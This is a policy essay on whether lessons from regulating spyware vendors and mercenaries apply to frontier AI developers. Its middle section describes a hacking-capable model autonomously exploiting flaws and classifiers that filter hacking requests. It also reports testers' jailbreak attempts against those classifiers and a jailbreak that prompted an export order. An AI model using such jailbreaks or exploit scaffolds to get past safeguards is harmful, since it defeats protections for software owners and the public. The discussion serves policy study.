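# Frontier AI developers compared with spyware vendors and mercenaries: which lessons transfer and which mislead

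## The three kinds of company and how to test a comparison between them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can both draft a contract and search a computer network for weak points. Governments have little experience regulating such companies, so policymakers and scholars look for precedents, often in two older industries, commercial spyware and private military services. Spyware vendors are private firms that sell software, mainly to governments, that secretly takes data from a target's device. Private military firms sell armed, training, intelligence or logistical services to states and others. Governments have been writing rules for hired fighters since the 1970s and for spyware exports since 2013, with many failures in both areas. The comparison appeals largely because people hope to avoid repeating those failures with AI.

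### One company of each kind

NSO Group, an Israeli firm, is the best-known spyware vendor. Its main product, Pegasus, breaks into a phone and lets the customer read and listen to what passes through it. NSO presents Pegasus as a tool against terrorism and organised crime. Its customers are government agencies, not all of them in dictatorships. Lubin reports in *Regulating Commercial Spyware* (2023) that the firm's co-founder said "almost all governments" in Europe used its tools. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware from a commercial vendor over the previous decade.

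The abuses continue. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. In December 2026 Poland's prime minister alleged that NSO had access to data that Pegasus collected. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) notes that the firm has long denied having such access.

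The usual example of a private military company is Executive Outcomes, a South African firm that fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. Sandline International did similar work in Sierra Leone and Papua New Guinea. By 2003 hundreds of companies had adopted the model, according to a report by Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on mercenaries, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its casebook. Shrinking armies had put large numbers of trained soldiers out of work. Many firms in the industry, usually called private military and security companies or contractors, never fire a shot. The Montreux Document, a non-binding text that 17 states endorsed in 2008, counts any private business that provides military or security services as a contractor, "irrespective of how they describe themselves".

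Frontier developers serve a much wider range of customers than spyware vendors or mercenaries do. Anthropic, a US company, offers its chatbot, Claude, to the public and sells businesses remote access, which lets them send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers. In 2025 it also introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security agencies. *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes how the Defense Department has used Claude widely and how Palantir, a data-analytics company with a large surveillance business, has built it into its products. US military personnel reportedly used Claude through Palantir's defence platform during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts this episode, the dispute that followed over whether a supplier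 may restrict lawful government use, and the presidential order of 27 February that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's systems.

*From PGP to Mythos* reports that only about 150 vetted companies and government organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, before a US order in June 2026 took it offline. Mythos's customer list looks a little like NSO's, unlike that of Anthropic's chatbot.

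### What "mercenary" means in law

In common speech, a mercenary is anyone who sells force for profit. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines the term far more narrowly. It lists six criteria, which the ICRC describes as cumulative, meaning that a person must meet all six. The criteria apply only to individuals, so one can ask whether people who work at NSO or Anthropic meet the definition, but not whether the companies do.

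| Article 47 criterion | Employee of a spyware vendor | Employee of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict | No; the job is to write and support software | No; the job is to train, sell and maintain models |
| Takes a direct part in the hostilities | Rarely if ever; many known targets were nowhere near a war | Rarely if ever; an engineer working alongside troops comes closest |
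| Fights essentially for private gain, on a promise by or for a warring party of pay well above that of comparable soldiers | No; the firm wants profit, but the employee draws a salary for technical work | No, for the same reason |
| Neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory it controls | Often yes, when the firm sells abroad | Usually no when the United States is at war and the employee lives there |
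| Not a member of a warring party's armed forces | Yes; many are former intelligence officers, but past service does not count | Yes, in the ordinary case |
| Not sent by a neutral state on official duty as a member of its armed forces | Yes, in the ordinary case | Yes, in the ordinary case |

The exclusion depends on the first three criteria. The last three only separate outsiders from regular soldiers and locals, and many civilians satisfy them. The second is the one a lawyer might contest, since experts have disagreed about whether supplying malware for known attacks is direct participation, but even if the lawyer won that point, the first and third would still have to be met.

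A regulator would also gain little if the label did fit. Article 47 is meant to deny a captured fighter the status of combatant and prisoner of war, a sanction poorly suited to a software company. The definition also applies only in international armed conflicts, and being a mercenary is not in itself a violation of the Geneva Conventions or their protocols, as the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out.

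A separate UN convention of 1989 does make mercenary activity a crime, along with recruiting, using, financing or training mercenaries. Its definition of a mercenary no longer requires direct participation in hostilities, and it also covers people recruited for a "concerted act of violence" to overthrow a government or break up a state. By 2010 only 32 states had joined. Rice (2024), in *Cyber Mercenaries Decoded*, thinks this definition suits cyberspace somewhat better but sees no settled way to decide when a digital operation counts as an act of violence. Secretly copying a rector's messages would be hard to fit under the definition.

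Armed contractors often fall outside the treaty definition of a mercenary too. An American guard hired by the US government for a war the United States is fighting does not meet the nationality criterion. *The legal status of private military contractors in international armed conflicts* places some contractors in a "grey zone" below the treaty threshold. Bernales Ballesteros considered the lack of a workable definition one of the greatest obstacles in the field and proposed a new one that would cover the companies' employees.

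"Mercenary spyware" is therefore a figure of speech. Rice traces it to about 2016, when the first revelations about Pegasus appeared and Ronald Deibert, the Citizen Lab's director, brought the phrase to public attention. Rice suspects that the word "mercenary" was chosen partly for its effect on a general audience. Readers who might have assumed that a state agency made the software could also learn from the word that a private business had made it for sale. The phrase then moved into official use. A European Parliament committee of inquiry wrote in 2023 that it "reflects very well the nature of the product and of the industry", and the Citizen Lab still uses it.

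Attempts to turn the mercenary metaphor back into a legal category have gone badly. In 2021 a UN working group defined "cyber-mercenaries" as actors who benefit from developing, maintaining and operating cyber capabilities and services that might be used in hostilities, in conflict or outside it. Rice objects that this definition covers firms that only test their clients' defences. Read literally, it would probably also cover Anthropic and much of the software industry.

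### Who draws the comparison

The law does not put these companies in one class, so comparing them is justified only if it teaches something, and people use the comparison for different purposes. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) represents analysts who want AI controls to take account of how spyware vendors evaded earlier ones. Others take the same history as a reason to expect AI controls to fail. *From PGP to Mythos* is subtitled "a brief history of export controls that didn't stop anyone", although its text is more careful and describes the results for encryption and spyware as very uneven.

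That article responded to a June 2026 order in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, and the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, attributes the reversal to the availability of comparable models elsewhere rather than to a general weakness of export controls.

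International lawyers make such comparisons for another purpose. Mouratidi, in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, compares suppliers of military AI with contractors and arms makers to see which existing rules apply to them. A lawyer can answer this question of classification without predicting whether any rule will work.

Optimists and pessimists about control mostly agree on what happened with spyware but disagree about why. A wider agreement might fix the problem if spyware got past controls because too few countries enforced them, but it would help much less if the cause was that code is easy to copy and move. AI policy faces the same problem only if the same cause applies to AI.

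### Testing a lesson

A lesson from another industry is a claim that some measure worked or failed there because a certain fact, the enabling condition, was true. The lesson transfers only where that condition is also present.

Courts often reason this way. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The ruling depended on the fact that she could not have examined the drink first. Another court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But it did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer, but the chance to inspect mattered more than the resemblance.

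These cases appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which also explains why counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is the same length as" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to think that lines of equal length do. More resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest life on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the more likely place for it.

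The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced the terms for the underlying distinction in 1966. Horizontal relations are similarities between two domains, such as spyware and AI. Vertical relations are connections within one domain, such as the link between a licensing rule and its effect on sales. Hesse required vertical relations to be causal, and held that an analogy fails if the second domain is shown to lack an essential property of the first. The weakness of this test is that which properties are essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Paul Bartha's 2010 account fixes this by starting from the vertical relation. An arguer must state the connection in the first domain that supports the conclusion (Bartha's "prior association"), then give reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second, with no critical difference to prevent it ("potential for generalization").

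The enabling-condition test is a plain version of Bartha's two steps for policy:

1. In the older industry, measure *M* had result *R* because condition *C* held.
2. Condition *C*, or something that does the same work, holds for frontier AI developers.
3. So *M* can plausibly be expected to have result *R* there.

"Plausibly" matters in the last line because a lesson that passes is worth acting on or trying out but may still work less well than hoped. If a lesson fails at the second step, the comparison no longer supports it. The measure might still work for AI for some unrelated reason, but someone would have to supply that reason. The first step is often the least certain. Spyware vendors, for example, have faced press exposure, lawsuits and sanctions within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say which of these harmed them.

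Comparing AI developers with spyware vendors can be useful even though a general-purpose model is very unlike a phone-hacking tool. Critics raise a similar objection to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, which are also a narrow class of technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and found that many of its uses do not need close similarity. For example, it is useful to learn why a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI.

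One lesson from mercenary law passes the test. Bernales Ballesteros listed changes of nationality among the loopholes in the treaties, because a fighter could take a new passport and cease to be a foreigner. The enabling condition is that the status the rule depends on is easier to change than the conduct the rule is meant to stop. The same condition holds for companies that buy AI services, since a parent company under restrictions can buy through a subsidiary in another country, as the Atlantic Council notes of Chinese groups with Singapore subsidiaries. A control that checks only a customer's formal nationality is therefore likely to miss some restricted buyers. This lesson covers only customers. The claim that a developer would itself move abroad to escape regulation is a separate causal claim, with its own condition to check.

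One lesson from spyware that does not transfer to AI is that outside investigators can expose abuse by examining victims' phones. This has worked repeatedly, most recently for Đokić, because Pegasus has to get into the victim's own device, where it can leave traces and has no innocent reason to be. If a security agency instead asks an AI model to sort through files the agency already holds on a dissident and pick out the dissident's friends, the model runs on a computer the dissident will never see. An investigator could examine every device the dissident owns and find no sign of it. The provider might have a record of the request, but a rule that relied on such records would be a different measure, and would depend on what the provider can see and is willing to disclose.

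## Tools built for coercion and models built for general use

Unlike a chatbot, Pegasus exists to break into phones. This difference is the most obvious reason to reject a comparison between spyware vendors and AI developers, and it affects whether a rule that works on spyware sales could also work on AI sales.

### Purpose-built, dual-use and general-purpose

A purpose-built coercive tool is designed mainly to spy on, intrude on or harm someone against their will. A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 think-tank briefing, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. A general-purpose model has many kinds of uses, and only a small share of them are coercive.

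General-purpose models are easy to confuse with dual-use items because both have civilian and military uses, but a general-purpose model has many more uses, and users can move between them more easily. An official can describe a typical dual-use item, such as a very precise machine tool, and name the few weapons jobs it might do. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general models are different because they are so easy to switch to a new field. A model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence, and one that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey concludes that outsiders usually have trouble telling civilian from military use of these models, though the difficulty varies. Hickey works for OpenAI, which sells such models, but the examples don't depend on that.

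Governments have used the term "dual-use" loosely. A 2023 US executive order applied it to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act avoids it. One can roughly sort products by how much of the business would remain without their coercive uses. NSO would have almost nothing left to sell, while a machine-tool maker would keep its factories and Anthropic would keep most of its customers.

### What a Pegasus customer bought

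The best evidence on what NSO sold comes from a lawsuit. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to put Pegasus on about 1,400 people's phones, and the damages trial took place in California in 2025. According to Courthouse News, an NSO vice president testified that Pegasus could download everything on a phone except its operating system. It could also switch on the microphone and camera, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). The Record quotes testimony that the customer had only to enter a phone number and press "Install", although the two sides disputed who was operating the system.

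Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, gave prices for the company's Pegasus spyware in a deposition that Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025) transcribes. Between 2018 and 2020, the list price in Europe was around $7 million for 15 targets at a time. That covered only "triggered" infection, which normally requires the target to do something, such as tap a link. "Covert" infection, which requires no action from the target, could cost another $1 million to $1.5 million. NSO had no covert methods in 2013, so it later offered them to older customers as an upgrade. The right to use Pegasus outside the customer's country could "maybe" add $1 million to $2 million. Gil was speaking from memory and accepted that some customers might have paid more than the list price.

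On those figures, a European agency that took both options would have paid roughly $9 million to $10.5 million. The basic package works out to about $470,000 for each phone monitored at a time, though an agency could presumably switch targets. The Times of Israel's *Israel's NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million* reports that the CIA and the FBI also paid NSO, a combined $7.6 million. The FBI bought the software for testing, and the CIA paid for a purchase by Djibouti.

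A court exhibit lists the locations of people attacked through WhatsApp. CTech's *Inside NSO’s WhatsApp hack* counts 1,223 targets in 51 countries, including 100 in India, 82 in Bahrain and 69 in Morocco. Mexico had the most, with 423 according to CTech and 456 according to heise online's *Court names details of 1223 attacks on WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware*. A target's location does not identify the customer. For example, eleven targets were in Syria, where NSO is not allowed to sell. NSO called the list an interpretation of information taken out of context.

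The exhibit also covers only one method of breaking into devices, over two months in spring 2019. NSO's head of research testified that the firm broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020. According to a Meta document based partly on NSO's own data, the WhatsApp method brought in $61.7 million in revenue over about the same period, with a profit between $21 million and $40 million.

Every item on NSO's price list measures intrusion. The customer chose how many people to spy on at once, whether the targets would have a chance to notice, and where they could be. NSO's lawyer told the court that the firm licensed Pegasus for specific territories and that it worked only in them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawyer names spyware customers in 2019 WhatsApp hack lawsuit*. An official reading a Pegasus contract would therefore learn a good deal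 about the buyer's plans.

### The argument from generality

An official would learn much less from a contract for an AI model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (the short pieces into which a model breaks text) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it produces. NSO's basic fee of $7 million would buy 175 billion tokens of output, and the invoice would not show whether the output was tax advice or a plan for breaking into a bank.

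People who think spyware rules are a poor guide to AI rely on this difference. Their argument has four steps:

1. A sale of spyware reveals its use.
2. So a government that controls the sale controls the use, and gives up little harmless work by refusing it.
3. A sale of access to a general-purpose model does not reveal its use.
4. So a government that controls the sale of models mostly burdens harmless work.

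The claim about spyware is too strong, because a sale of Pegasus reveals the kind of act the buyer has in mind but not the victim. An agency can use the same licence to target a drug trafficker or a reporter, and the people attacked through WhatsApp included 100 journalists and human rights activists. An export official can deny Pegasus to an agency but cannot limit the agency to using it on traffickers. The argument needs only the weaker claim that almost every use of Pegasus involves breaking into somebody's device, with rare exceptions such as the FBI's testing. Refusing a licence may well block a lawful kidnapping investigation, which is a real loss, but it will not stop anyone from doing ordinary work such as writing a contract or checking a payroll.

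The claim that the sale of an AI model does not reveal how it will be used is well supported, but people who accept it can favor different policies. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, agree that companies and armed forces are adapting commercial models for military use. Their main worry is surveillance and the selection of targets, because developers train these models on large amounts of personal data that is also useful for finding people. They call for more control. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and they think military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models. The claim about sales is not an objection to either proposal, because neither tries to control use by controlling sales.

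Anthropic has published some evidence on how much of the work is harmless. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for requests about hacking, about biology and chemistry, and about copying the model's abilities into a rival. It reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a rough guide to the amount of misuse, because the filters catch some innocent requests, presumably miss some harmful ones, and don't look for other coercive uses, such as sorting a dissident's messages. Still, a rule that cuts off every session to stop a few per cent of them also blocks a lot of harmless work, as customers found when the export order of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline.

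### A general model with a talent for hacking

Claude Mythos is the hardest case for the argument. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, because of what it could do to other people's software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one test, they gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no security training also asked the model to look overnight for a way to break into a system, and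 it had found one by morning.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it access and directed it to attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that the model's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

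Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, though its abilities sound like those of a product NSO might sell. Carlini and colleagues attribute the hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, and say the same improvements made the model much better at repairing flaws.

Testers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Mythos a short instruction that amounted to "find a security vulnerability". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report, with a demonstration attack if it had found something. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and revealed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

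Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in its browser, Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, compared with 22 from earlier work with Opus 4.6. An attacker could give Mythos the same code and the same instruction, and would get the same report. Their actions would differ only afterwards, when Mozilla writes a fix and the attacker writes an exploit. Even a request for an exploit doesn't prove that the user is an attacker, since defenders build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. A supplier can learn more from a sale of Mythos than from a sale of an ordinary chatbot, because the buyer probably wants it for security work, but it can't tell from the sale whose security the buyer intends to improve or break. To learn that, the supplier has to look at who is asking and whose software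 they want to examine.

Mozilla thinks making flaws easier to find will favour defenders in the end, because flaws are finite and attackers have always needed only one that nobody else had found. It had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier is also optimistic about the long run but expects a more dangerous period first, because many systems never receive fixes and flaws seem easier to exploit than to repair.

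Schneier also suspects that Anthropic restricted Mythos partly because it was expensive to run. The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was about as good at finding flaws, and a security company called Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. If Schneier is right, "hacking model" is not a stable category, because a rule written for Mythos in April 2026 would soon have applied to most leading models and to the harmless work people do with them.

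### Whether the dangerous part comes off

A critic could reply that generality is an excuse. A company that sells mostly harmless goods can still sell a dangerous one, and the harmless goods are no reason to ignore it. A chemical supplier must follow the rules on nerve-gas ingredients even if most of its sales are fertiliser.

Anthropic's own products give this objection its best support. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released together in June 2026, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and an older, weaker model answers any that fall into a forbidden area. Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers for hacking. Anthropic also planned to lift the biology and chemistry classifiers for some biologists while keeping the hacking ones. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the versions Anthropic released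 in November 2026 follow the same pattern. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that Anthropic has approved.

The company has separated a dangerous use from a general product and kept selling the product without it. A developer that can do this can hardly claim that every control would cripple ordinary work.

The evidence on how well this separation works is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters generally) in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. A narrower jailbreak then prompted the US export order. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*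 (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

The filters also hinder legitimate work more in some fields than in others. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic gave the example of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. Its models had become good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of such a virus. That ability helps people design treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic could not cleanly separate the two uses, so it blocked broadly and promised to narrow the filters later. Biologists could still fairly make the argument from generality in the summer of 2026.

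Separation also requires the model to stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Anthropic has left the hacking skill in Fable and put a check between it and the user, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers. The chemical supplier can leave the nerve-gas ingredient out of the delivery, while a developer that releases a model's parameters releases every skill the model has. Training may make some skills harder to reach, but if hacking ability grows out of general coding ability, as it did with Mythos, it will be difficult to remove cleanly.

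Pricing is another reason not to treat Mythos as equivalent to spyware. NSO charged extra for each increase in intrusion, but Anthropic charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, so it earns no more per token when a customer gains access to Mythos's hacking skill. Anthropic could still profit from the publicity, as Schneier suggests, and a developer could charge a premium for dangerous access in future.

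Existing export rules are poorly suited to a single model offered as two services, Fable and Mythos. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation exclude software that is "generally available to the public". If officials applied that phrase literally to AI services, Fable would probably fall outside the controls and Mythos might fall inside them.

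### Versions for one kind of customer

An outsider can infer more about the use of some AI products than about the use of Mythos. Anyone who learns of a Claude Gov sale knows that the customer is a national-security agency, but not much about the task, since such agencies also translate documents and write memos. *Mind the Gap* describes AI companies going further and working with armed forces to retrain commercial models on military data. Each such step narrows the range of likely uses. Hickey mentions two systems that were on trial in 2024 for assessing and planning battles: Donovan, from the data company Scale AI, and Palantir's AIP. A buyer of a battle-planning system will probably use it to plan battles, even if the underlying model is also used for ordinary tasks such as homework help.

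A product built for offensive hacking would go further still. Hickey lists such operations among the uses that states were already exploring. Building one would require fairly modest additions to a general model. Anthropic's researchers wrote scaffolds, software that gives a model tools and a routine to follow, and Mythos used them to turn flaws into exploits without human help. A company would be selling a purpose-built coercive tool if it packaged a similar scaffold with a general model, added ways to reach a target's network and sold the result to intelligence agencies. That company could not rely on the argument from generality, because a government could refuse the sale without interrupting any harmless work. The developer of the underlying model still could, at least against a rule on all sales of the model.

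Computers raised the same problem long before AI. According to Al Jazeera's *How corporations have collaborated with US military over the decades*, IBM made calculators that the US military used to work out the paths of shells in the Second World War. In Vietnam, according to *Computers and Vietnam* (1988), the armed forces used computer data to analyse "every facet of the war effort". In Operation Igloo White, a US campaign against supply traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, IBM mainframes at a base in Thailand reportedly processed signals from hidden sensors so controllers could decide where to send aircraft. Banks and insurers were also using the same family of machines for their accounts.

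Requiring a licence for every IBM mainframe would have been a poor way to control that bombing, because the requirement would have fallen mainly on banks. The installation in Thailand, however, was a particular system for a particular customer, and anyone who saw the specification could have guessed its purpose. The fact that IBM's machines were general-purpose also did not settle what the company owed to the people its customers harmed. The Intercept (2024) reports that IBM's employees were still pressing the company over its work for the Israeli military, which dates from the 1960s.

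As a whole, AI developers' products are very unlike Pegasus, and a rule that treated every sale of Claude or ChatGPT like a sale of spyware would mostly affect harmless work. The difference is smaller for Mythos, which Anthropic itself offers only to approved organisations, and it nearly disappears for a model that someone has adapted to break into networks or choose targets. Regulators who want to apply a spyware rule to AI should therefore start with the version being sold and what its buyers can do with it, whatever else the developer sells.

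## Small specialised vendors and large, widely used developers

The companies differ even more than their products do. NSO took in $243 million in 2020 and had about 750 employees in 2021. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company sold that year, but at that rate OpenAI was selling roughly eighty times as much as NSO had in 2020. Its sales may have exceeded those of the whole spyware trade, which is usually estimated at $12 billion a year. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 Atlantic Council study of the market, traced that estimate to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

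| Measure | NSO Group | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $243 million in 2020 | Above $30 billion a year, at the rate of April 2026 | Above $20 billion a year, at the rate of late 2025 |
| Staff | About 750 in 2021, before it cut 100 jobs in 2022 | Thousands | Thousands |
| Customers | 60 agencies in 40 countries, by its own count in 2021 | The public, and more than 300,000 businesses in 2025 | More than 800 million people a week in 2025, and businesses |
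| Share of income from governments | All of it, by its own account | Small | Small |
| Cost of starting again elsewhere | Low; its first big investors put in $1.8 million | Billions of dollars, mostly for computing | Billions of dollars, mostly for computing |

NSO depends on a few dozen customers, so each one matters a great deal. It said in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, or over $20 million each. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* points out that the company's newest report omits its total number of customers. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Those were not their only government sales, but losing that contract would have cost either company no more than about 1% of a year's revenue at the rates in the table.

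The last row of the table matters most for regulation. NSO's founders set up the company in 2010 and finished the first version of Pegasus in 2011. Phone makers have since hardened their products and exploits have become more expensive, so a newcomer would need more money today. But it would still mainly need a small group of skilled people, some flaws unknown to the phone makers and an introduction to a security ministry.

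### How spyware vendors move and rename themselves

The Atlantic Council's researchers began with the vendors that Amnesty International, the Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press had exposed. They then searched company registers and business databases for everyone connected to those vendors. A vendor counted if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil society researchers described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. Each entry needed at least two public sources. The first edition of their dataset covers 1992 to 2023 and has 435 entries in 42 countries, of which only 49 are vendors. Most of the rest are people (179) and investors (95). *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the data to 2024, with 561 entries in 46 countries, and found that the earlier patterns had held.

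The sample over-represents firms that got caught, because the search started from them, and it leaves out anyone who never registered a business. In the update, the researchers recorded a firm as active if they found no sign either that it was active in 2024 or that it had closed, so the data probably make vendors look a little more durable than they are.

They found that founders of vendors and suppliers had been involved in 2.2 companies on average, which is ordinary for start-ups. The name changes are more unusual. Candiru, an Israeli vendor, has changed its name four times and is now Saito Tech. The parent company of Appin, an Indian hacking firm, became Mobile Online Order Management, then Chemieast Engineering, then Sunkissed Organic Farms. In September 2026, three members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to blacklist the company under that last name, along with two other Indian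 firms, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026).

The study reports an average of 1.4 name changes per entity, but also that only seven of the 49 vendors (14.3%) changed their name. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the average counts only entities that did change. A larger share of holding companies, 34.4%, changed names. Their changes may do more than vendors' to hide who profits, because holding companies sit between a vendor and its owners.

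The study's other main pattern is jurisdiction hopping, in which a vendor sets up subsidiaries, branches or partners in other countries to gain from their laws or markets. QuaDream is the usual example. Two former NSO employees and a former military official founded it in Israel in 2016. A year later it set up InReach in Cyprus. QuaDream later told a court that InReach's "sole purpose" was to promote QuaDream's products within the European Union. By 2020 the two companies were suing each other. In April 2023 the Citizen Lab exposed QuaDream's tools, and QuaDream reportedly prepared to shut down, though it remained on the Israeli register.

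The Atlantic Council's 2026 article on AI controls describes QuaDream as a vendor that opened a foreign subsidiary once export controls restricted it. The 2024 study doesn't fully support this. It calls InReach a supplier, set up to give QuaDream access to European customers, and doesn't mention any export control that QuaDream was trying to escape. QuaDream opened a sales office abroad and quarrelled with it, but the company stayed in Israel and wound down there when researchers published what it was doing.

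Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, fits the argument better. Its organiser used Cyprus as a base to reach the European market, and its companies were spread over several countries. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned two people and five companies in the group. The Atlantic Council counted another five companies in the group that the Treasury had not sanctioned.

Export controls can also fail when a vendor does not relocate. Italy revoked the export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan vendor, in 2016. The company stayed in Italy, found a Swiss-based buyer in 2019 and continued as Memento Labs.

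These manoeuvres work because a spyware vendor has very little to move and very few people to inform. Its buyers are agencies that already know the founders, often through a broker. In Mexico alone, Graham and colleagues identified ten companies that resold or brokered spyware. Outsiders also get limited help from company registers. The Czech register records former names and past investors, but the Israeli and Indian registers give little beyond a firm's current name, address, registration number and date of incorporation.

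### What would hold a frontier developer in place

For ordinary commercial reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic sign contracts with European customers through Irish companies, much as QuaDream sold through a company in Cyprus. But the parent controls the models that the Irish subsidiary sells access to, so an order to the parent also affects the subsidiary's customers. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, Europeans lost access to them along with everyone else.

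Leaving the country would be harder for a large developer. Friar put OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and a developer can't move its data centres outside the country. It could send the trained parameters, which are only a file, but that may itself need an export licence. It would also need new chips abroad to train a successor or serve its customers, and the US government controls exports of the best chips.

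Investors and staff also make it hard for a large developer to move. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, and investors who put in that much have lawyers and a say in where the company goes. A few dozen engineers might follow a founder to Cyprus, but most of a staff of several thousand, with mortgages and children in school, would not. A stock-exchange listing would add to these constraints, since a listed company has to publish its accounts and tell shareholders about legal risks. NSO itself considered listing in Tel Aviv in early 2021, at a reported value of $2 billion. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users also can't hide by registering under an unrelated name.

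A developer could still relocate to a country whose government could offer cheap power, capital and a supply of chips. But it would need that government's agreement, and probably the US government's as well, so the move would involve negotiation between states, whereas QuaDream only had to file a registration form.

Skilled people move between AI companies much as they do in the spyware trade. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In spyware, QuaDream's founders came from NSO, and Shalev Hulio, who co-founded NSO and ran it until 2022, has since started Dream, which sells cyber defence to governments (Stan, 2026, *Pegasus creator's Dream targets Latin America's new right*). The Atlantic Council's 2026 article therefore recommends that AI export policy track key individuals tied to restricted companies. That seems sensible for spyware, where the business depends mostly on know-how. But someone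 who leaves a frontier AI developer to start another still needs billions of dollars and a great many chips, so a regulator would probably notice a new developer sooner by watching chips and investors than by tracking people's careers.

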